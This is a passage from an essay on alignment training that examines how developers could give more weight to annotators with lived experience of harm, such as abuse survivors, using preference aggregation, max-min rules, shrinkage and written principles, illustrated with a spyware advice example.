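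This protects large groups of people who vote differently from the majority, but sufferers may not form such a group. If 20 survivors of torture in a group of 500 all rejected a statement, they would lower the group's agreement by no more than four percentage points. Huang and colleagues note that people who suffer disproportionate harm are well placed to recognise it, but they screened participants only for having heard of generative AI and gave everyone's votes equal weight. They chose not to compare demographic groups, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that anyone spoke for a group.

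Voters still considered minorities when all votes counted equally. One of the winning rules asked for answers that are understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own list of principles did not specifically cover. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's on all nine social dimensions tested, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. Voters can evidently care about people whose lives they haven't lived, but they may not know what those people need, and supporting a general rule about accessibility doesn't require that knowledge.

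Many of the winning rules were vaguer still, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Values cards are more specific, and the stories give people a reason to change their minds, whereas people voting on a bare statement have only their existing beliefs to go on. So the moral graph should give experience a better chance of persuading others. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two similar votes of their own, with 300 people each, one of them on the abortion question. They report that participants in their trial were more satisfied with the process than the voters were, but not whether views that came from experience did worse in the vote, which would be the more useful comparison here.

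### Moral graphs since the trial

The institute planned a larger graph, with 100 questions instead of three and participants from around the world, and a version of ChatGPT trained on it. It doesn't seem to have published either. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised a model, a dataset and an academic paper. The final report on the grant says the funding came from other sources and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

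In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model that marks which value influenced each part of its answer. It has no accompanying paper.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, December 2025) presents moral graphs as part of a much broader programme for aligning AI and institutions with what people value. It describes such approaches as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and leaves open whether moral graphs can work for larger and more diverse populations. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial's test of whether values drawn from experience rise without extra weight, on abortion or any other topic.

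WiseLLama can't substitute for that test, because the institute trained it on synthetic conversations. For each question, a language model worked out what would matter to someone in the user's situation, and the training answers were based on that. The values therefore came from a language model's idea of what matters to people in trouble, and there were no interviews to check it against.

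## How the weight could enter sampling and aggregation

The abortion trial relied on outsiders to recognise wisdom. Developers who don't want to do that can build extra weight for experience into training. They can recruit more people who have suffered, count each of their judgments more than once, or combine everyone's judgments by a rule that protects small groups. These options can produce different chatbots from the same answers.

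Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her partner has put spyware on her phone. Answer A tells her to remove it at once. Answer B tells her to leave it alone until she has somewhere safe to go, because he will notice when it stops working. The developer asks 1,000 annotators which answer is better. The 970 who have never experienced partner abuse prefer A by 70% to 30%. The 30 who have experienced it prefer B by 80% to 20%. B gets 291 votes from the large group and 24 from the small one, or 31.5% of the total.

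### From votes to scores

Developers usually turn such comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%.

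To find the scores, as Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) explain in *MaxMin-RLHF*, developers look at the probability the model gave to each choice that an annotator actually made. They adjust the scores until the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, called the loss, is as small as possible. To count some annotators more than others, they multiply each annotator's term by a weight w:

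Loss = −Σ w × log P(the annotator's choice)

For a single pair of answers, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the weighted share of the votes. If everyone has a weight of 1, the model predicts that people prefer A 68.5% of the time, which puts A's score 0.78 points above B's.

Developers can use the same weighted loss for other purposes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight to annotators who contradict themselves, and to questions on which annotators disagree a lot. The second suggestion could backfire here, because people have good reason to disagree about the spyware question.

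A lead of 0.78 points can have a large effect on the finished chatbot. Developers train it to give answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. If A and B were equally likely before training, the odds of A over B afterward are e^(0.78/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the chatbot gives B 31.5% of the time, in line with the vote. When β is 0.1, it gives B about once in 2,400 answers.

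Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a chatbot that keeps to the predicted proportions. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that it does as much good or harm to each person as a chatbot that picks an annotator at random for every question and follows that annotator's choice. In the example, the second chatbot would follow someone with experience of abuse 3% of the time. Developers who pool everyone's feedback therefore set weights when they choose whom to recruit, even if they don't think about weights.

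### Extra votes or extra people

The table shows what happens to the example as the developer counts each experienced annotator more times, with β at 0.1.

| Votes per experienced annotator | B's share of the vote | Effective sample size | How often the chatbot gives B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5% | 1,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 5 | 36.7% | 729 | 1 in 235 |
| 10 | 41.8% | 406 | 1 in 28 |
| 21.6 | 50% | 175 | 1 in 2 |

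B ties only when each experienced annotator has a weight of about 21.6. Even with a weight of five, users would rarely see a difference.

Effective sample size, in the statistician Leslie Kish's formula, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It estimates how many equally weighted people would give an equally precise result. At a weight of 21.6, the developer pays 1,000 annotators but gets the precision of about 175, and the margin of error on B's share grows from about three percentage points to more than seven.

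Most of that imprecision comes from relying on 30 people. If 24 of 30 prefer B, the true figure among everyone with their experience could plausibly be from 63% to 90%. The weight needed for a tie would then range from 50 down to 16, so a developer who chose 21.6 to produce a tie would be fitting the rule to the opinions of those 30 people.

Recruiting more people with the experience avoids this. With 647 such annotators instead of 30, and the same 80% to 20% split among them, B reaches 50% with one vote per person. If the budget allows only 1,000 annotators, 400 of them need to have the experience. In a jury-learning system, about five of the twelve seats would have to go to them. The new recruits may also disagree with the first 30, which giving the first 30 more weight could not reveal.

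The drawback is the cost of finding them. If 3% of people have the relevant experience, the developer has to screen about 21,600 people to find 647. For survivors of torture or patients with cluster headache, finding that many may be unaffordable, and extra votes may be the only option left.

### How much weight accuracy would justify

The figure of 21.6 is only the weight at which B ties. If experienced annotators deserve extra votes because they judge better, their weight should depend on how much better they judge.

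In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best way to weight people's votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. If people make their mistakes independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the vote of a person who is right with probability p should have a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of their odds of being right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) restates the result.

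Suppose the experienced annotators are right 80% of the time about questions like this one, and the others 60% of the time. The weights are then log 4 (1.39) and log 1.5 (0.41). Each experienced annotator should therefore count about 3.4 times as much as any other, which raises B's share to only 34.8%. A weight of 21.6 would be justified only if the experienced annotators were wrong at most once in about 6,000 judgments.

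The result changes if the other annotators know almost nothing about the question. If they are right 51% of the time, an experienced annotator who is right 80% of the time should count about 35 times as much as one of them, and B wins easily. The case for a very large weight therefore depends less on sufferers being excellent judges than on everyone else being barely better than chance. Other annotators might be that unreliable about how a violent partner reacts when his spyware stops working, but they are much less likely to be that unreliable about whether an answer is clear or polite.

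Developers also have to estimate how accurate people are. Berend and Kontorovich show that when accuracy has to be estimated from past answers, no rule is best in every case. Someone who answered five out of five test questions correctly would get an infinite weight if the developer treated that record as their true accuracy. For cases with few test questions, they analyse a simpler weight, accuracy minus one half. In the example, this gives weights of 0.3 and 0.1, a ratio of three to one. Either method needs test questions with known answers. Advocates may know what usually happened after women removed spyware, but there is no known answer to how bad it is to live under surveillance.

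### When people make the same mistakes

The votes in the example don't fit the assumption that annotators make mistakes independently. If B is the better answer, about 60% of the general annotators should have chosen it, but only 30% did. If A is better, about 80% of the experienced annotators should have chosen it, but only 20% did. So either the mistakes within one group were correlated, or the two groups were judging different things. Applying the log-odds rule anyway would give odds of more than 10^57 to 1 that A is better.

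*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, calculates how many independent votes a group is worth as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that when errors are positively correlated, there is a limit to how much independent evidence more judges can add. At a correlation of 0.1, even a million people are worth fewer than ten independent votes.

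If the correlation is 0.1 within both groups, the 970 general annotators count as 9.9 independent votes and the 30 experienced ones as 7.7, so the large group loses nearly all of its advantage in numbers. Multiplying these figures by each group's margin and its log-odds weight gives 1.6 in favour of A and 6.4 in favour of B, and B wins. The calculation is rough, but it shows that a large majority can mislead when its members all lack the same piece of information.

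Shared mistakes can just as easily weaken the case for experience. Suppose all 30 came through one support group, where they learned the same advice, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. They are worth only 1.9 independent votes, and the two sides are about even. Recruiting through several organisations, and asking people to rate the answers before they discuss them, would lower that correlation. The developer would have to estimate the correlation for both groups before claiming that accuracy supports any particular weight.

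### Rules that protect the worst-served group

The max-min rule compares the share of each group that an answer satisfies and picks the answer whose lowest share is highest. It doesn't depend on which group judges better. Suppose answer A satisfies 70% of the general annotators and 20% of the experienced ones, while answer B satisfies 30% and 80%. The lowest share is 20% for A and 30% for B, so max-min picks B. Group size doesn't affect the choice, so with the same percentages the result would be the same for 30 experienced annotators or 30,000.

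Max-min can do better if the chatbot may vary its answers. Giving A half the time and B the other half satisfies 50% of each group. But it would be odd to choose a frightened woman's safety advice at random. The chatbot could instead ask whether her partner is likely to notice.

Chakraborty and colleagues built a training method on this rule. It first sorts annotators into groups by how they judge. It assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its new members, and repeats. At each step of training the chatbot, it finds the group with the lowest score and trains the chatbot to raise that group's score.

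One test of max-min training used two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, an ordinary reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. A chatbot trained on that lopsided data beat the untrained version 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. Max-min training raised those figures to 57.5% and 60%, so the minority gained a lot without any loss to the majority. However, the test used only 50 questions, and GPT-4 also judged the answers.

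This method would not necessarily protect people who have suffered. Because the software groups people by their choices, it could put the 24 experienced annotators who chose B with the 291 others who chose B, and the other six experienced annotators with the majority. A developer who wants to protect people with a particular history has to record which annotators have that history.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) starts with groups that the developer has already defined. Its method gives each group a weight and raises that weight whenever the chatbot predicts the group's choices badly. In the spyware example, this would continue until the chatbot predicted both groups equally badly, at 50% for each answer. The experienced annotators would then hold 40% of the total weight, equivalent to counting each of them 21.6 times. If there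 were only five of them, four of whom preferred B, each would count about 129 times. *MPO* (2025) likewise treats max-min as a more general form of training on a weighted sum. The developer therefore still chooses a weight, but does so by letting the disagreement determine it.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved results for the worst-served countries and narrowed the gap between countries. However, they specified which group's view the model should predict, so it could learn a different answer for each country. A chatbot can't do that if it has no information about whether its user has been abused. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that the method may be too cautious and lower average performance, and they suggest a compromise between the average and the worst case.

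Wojtowicz and colleagues examine a milder rule, which sets a minimum below which nobody's satisfaction may fall and otherwise maximizes everyone's combined satisfaction. If the minimum in the example were 40%, the chatbot could give A two thirds of the time, satisfying 57% of the general annotators. They prove that such a minimum works like giving extra weight to exactly those people who would otherwise fall below it. In data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, ordinary training left some worse off than a model that chose at random would have. A minimum prevented this, but protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences considerably reduced everyone else's satisfaction.

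All these rules give power to whoever defines the groups. Suppose ten of the general annotators are police officers who all prefer A. If the developer makes them a separate group, B satisfies none of them, and max-min switches to A. When a group is small, one person can also reverse the decision. If one of the five experienced annotators switched from B to A, the split would go from four against one to three against two. A would then satisfy at least 40% of each group and B at least 30%, so max-min would choose A.

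### Keeping disagreement in the data

Experiments from 2025 suggest that how developers combine ratings can matter more than whose ratings they use. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to questions involving gender. People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven models on the ratings and measured how much less toxic the models became.

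Training on every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, and training on the average rating for each answer lowered it by 0.229. Majority voting lowered it by 0.158, and keeping only the answers on which everyone agreed lowered it by 0.039. Averaging did much better than majority voting even though both leave just one rating per answer. The advantage seems to come mostly from preserving information about disagreement, rather than from the extra data a model gets when every rating is kept.

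By comparison, models trained on women's ratings were only 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. The researchers did not ask about suffering, so a group defined by severe abuse might make a larger difference. But if a developer gives survivors extra votes and then combines the ratings by majority vote, using the majority may lose more than the extra votes gained.

Black participants had rated the answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, yet models trained on Black participants' ratings scored as less emotionally aware. A group that rates more generously can teach a model a lower standard, as with the wheelchair users who rated spinal injury as less bad. The result also depends on GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of the White participants.

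### What to do with very small groups

If only a few people have had an experience, their average is an unreliable guide to what others like them would say. Statisticians often deal with this by shrinkage, which moves a small group's figure towards the overall figure, and does so less as the group grows. One simple version adds 30 imaginary people who vote in the same proportions as the whole pool. The 30 experienced annotators' figure for B then falls from 80% to about 56%. For five people, four of whom chose B, the figure would be 38%, and for 300 people with the same split it would be 76%.

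A similar idea works for whole reward models. *PAFO* (2026) describes training a model on everyone's comparisons and then on the minority's alone, so that the second stage starts from what the minority shares with others. This needs less data from the minority than training from scratch.

Shrinkage is a disadvantage when a group's judgments are valuable because they differ from everybody else's. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. The training gave less weight to a judgment the more strongly a general reward model disagreed with it. With one setting of the formula, an experienced annotator who chose B in the spyware example would get a weight of 0.46, and one who chose A would get full weight.

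Giving less weight to disagreement predicted people's choices with 61.1% accuracy across all of a country's comparisons, slightly worse than ordinary training at 62.1%. Emphasising disagreement did much worse, at 56.6%. But it did best on the comparisons where the country's people and the general model disagreed, reaching 46.7%, against 27.4% for ordinary training and 18.2% for giving less weight to disagreement. Oh and colleagues' most accurate method on the full test first removed most of the comparisons on which everyone agreed. It reached 63.4% overall but only 28.7% on the disputed comparisons.

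Oh and colleagues don't consider a high score on the disputed comparisons good in itself, since some of those judgments may be mistaken or harmful. But the disputed comparisons are the main reason a developer would consult abuse survivors about spyware. Shrinking towards people with similar experiences, such as stalking victims, would be safer than shrinking towards the public.

### Separate questions and narrow vetoes

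Much of the difficulty comes from asking a single question, "which answer is better?", and looking for one weight to suit it. The developer could instead ask three separate questions. Experienced annotators and advocates could have most of the weight on the factual question of how the partner is likely to react if the spyware disappears. Survivors who have lived through both surveillance and a confrontation could have most of the weight on how bad another two weeks of surveillance would be compared with a confrontation. A wider group could then decide what the chatbot should say after seeing both sets of answers.

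Ali and colleagues' ratings show why a single score loses information. People rated about a fifth of the answers they considered emotionally aware as toxic too. Even with separate scores, someone has to decide how to combine them, and a model may have to give up some of one quality to gain another. In the same experiments, models trained to be both less toxic and more emotionally aware improved less on toxicity than models trained on toxicity alone.

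Where a mistake could get someone killed, adding up scores may be the wrong approach, since high scores for clarity and friendliness could offset a low score for safety. A narrow veto avoids this. Suppose five people with experience of partner abuse check only whether following each answer would alert the abuser. Each person spots 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones. If any one of them can block an answer, almost no dangerous answers get through, but the panel also blocks 41% of the safe ones. If blocking an answer takes three objections, the panel catches 94% of the dangerous answers and blocks fewer than 1% of the safe ones.

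Those figures again assume that people make mistakes independently. The veto also works only because the question is narrow. If the same five people could block anything they found upsetting, they would disagree much more, as the survivors in the abuse study disagreed about which answers were usable.

### Exaggeration and false claims

Extra weight gives people a reason to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) proves that with some existing methods, including max-min training, an annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. It also shows that, with one method that adds up everyone's estimated preferences, a single dishonest annotator can in the worst case ruin the result by claiming to care intensely about something the others are indifferent to. Yet the paper proves that any method that fully removes the incentive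 to misreport can do worse than the best possible outcome by a factor as large as the number of annotators.

Using medians can partly remedy exaggeration. If five people rate a harm 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the median is 4, and the person who said 6 would not raise it by saying 10. But a median also gives 30 people among 1,000 very little influence, however strongly they feel.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find the same tension. If people only say which answer they prefer, and the developer has fixed everyone's weight in advance, nobody can gain by lying. But such a rule ignores how much people care, and it fails most badly when a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way. That pattern did not generally arise in the four datasets they examined, on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. It could easily arise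 with extreme pain, if patients urgently want something that others find slightly annoying.

Fixing the weights in advance also doesn't stop people from lying about who they are. If claiming past suffering raises someone's weight from 1 to 21.6, even people who vote honestly have a reason to make the claim falsely. When the real group is rare, a low rate of lying can distort the result. If 3% of the 970 general annotators falsely say that they have been abused, there are 29 impostors to 30 real survivors. If the impostors vote like the other general annotators, the apparent survivors' support for B drops from 80% to 55%. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) describes this problem in online research, where most people answered screening questions honestly but many of those who got into studies were impostors.

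In 2020, Ekin Ok and colleagues reported that people who frequently signalled both their suffering and their virtue scored higher on average for manipulative, narcissistic and callous traits. They were also more likely to cheat for money in a coin-flipping game. The study measured how often people advertised their victimhood, which is different from answering truthfully when a researcher asks, so it doesn't show that people who report suffering are usually lying. But it suggests that a developer who gives influence to whoever comes forward most insistently will attract some manipulative or dishonest people.

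The best protection against false claims of suffering is to remove the reward for making them. Developers can ask about many experiences without revealing which one matters, as the abuse study did, and pay people the same whether or not they qualify. They can repeat a question weeks later to check for consistency, though trauma can make honest people inconsistent too. They can ask a shelter or a patients' group to confirm that someone is a member, while letting people who never sought help qualify another way. Demanding official records would catch more impostors but also exclude many real survivors. Limiting any one person's weight would reduce the damage from liars who aren't caught.

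### What the work costs the people who do it

Annotators who have suffered may have to spend hours reading about what hurt them. Suppose a developer has 2,000 comparisons about partner abuse and wants each one rated by five people who have experienced it. Thirty annotators would have to make about 333 ratings each, which at two minutes per rating is about 11 hours of reading about abuse. With 647 annotators, it would be about half an hour each. Recruiting more widely therefore spreads the burden as well as improving the estimate.

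Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, cite reports that annotation contractors in Kenya reviewed violent and disturbing material for less than $2 an hour while the profits went elsewhere. They argue that authority over AI systems should depend on people's exposure to harm from those systems, not on fixed identities. Their examples of exposed people include content moderators and people whom automated systems misclassify. By this standard, the Kenyan contractors would have a claim to be heard because the annotation work itself harmed them.

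That is a sensible reason to consult people, but like other arguments from fairness, it favours those most exposed now over those who have suffered most. In Coyne's terms, it supports giving them authority but doesn't show that their ratings are more accurate.

A developer who asks survivors for help should at least pay them as consultants, let them skip any item without losing pay, and tell them what happened to their advice. The developer could also assign them the comparisons on which they are likely to disagree with others. A developer has little reason to make someone who has been abused read an answer that everyone agrees is rude.

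### When AI raters apply written principles

These calculations assume that people rate the answers, but AI now does much of this work. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that preference data often comes from the judgments of language models. According to Anthropic, Claude uses its constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. A system like that may have no survivors among its raters whose ratings could be weighted 21.6 times.

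Adding more AI raters doesn't replace people who have suffered. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges on questions with known answers. Their errors were so similar that the panel was worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel in *SynthAVE* had 21 judges, made by giving different instructions to several families of models, and was worth about 2.6 independent votes. Judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families. Telling one model to answer as an abuse survivor, a torture survivor and a patient in pain would therefore produce three mostly redundant judges.

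Experience has to enter earlier, when people write the principles. A principle such as "help users protect their privacy" would lead many raters to prefer A. At a drafting meeting, a survivor could try to persuade the developer to add that the chatbot should consider whether the person who installed spyware will notice before it advises anyone to remove it. If the developer accepts that sentence, it applies to every conversation about spyware, even if only one person thought of it. If the developer rejects it, the survivor's view has no effect, whereas averaging gives even a small group a small influence.

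When a developer meets with survivors, their reasons matter more than their numbers, so it needs to invite people who can explain what goes wrong and give them enough time to do so. Anthropic said that it had sought feedback from outside experts and would probably consult people in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other disciplines on later versions of its written guidance. A process that recruits by discipline would include people who have experienced abuse or extreme pain only by luck. A public survey may miss them too, since a random sample can easily contain nobody with a rare experience. In August 2025, OpenAI described how it had asked about 1,000 people around the world for their views and changed parts of its own written guidance where they disagreed with it.

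Under the constitution, Claude should also imagine the range of people who might plausibly be sending a message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. For the spyware question, that range includes women in danger, worried parents and perhaps a partner checking whether his victim has found him out. How well an AI rater imagines these people depends on the text it was trained on, and people who have been in danger can tell the developer whom it has left out.

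Even a good principle can go wrong when a model applies it. An AI rater applying a principle about not alerting abusers might mark down a plain answer to someone who got spyware from an unsafe download. Developers should keep a set of cases that experienced annotators have rated, along with their reasons, and compare the AI rater's choices with theirs. If the rater agrees with 70% of the general annotators' choices but only 40% of the experienced annotators', the developer can review the disputed cases, rewrite the principle and test it on cases that haven't been used yet. A few hundred careful ratings could be enough, so developers could ask far less of each survivor than if survivors had to supply the training data.
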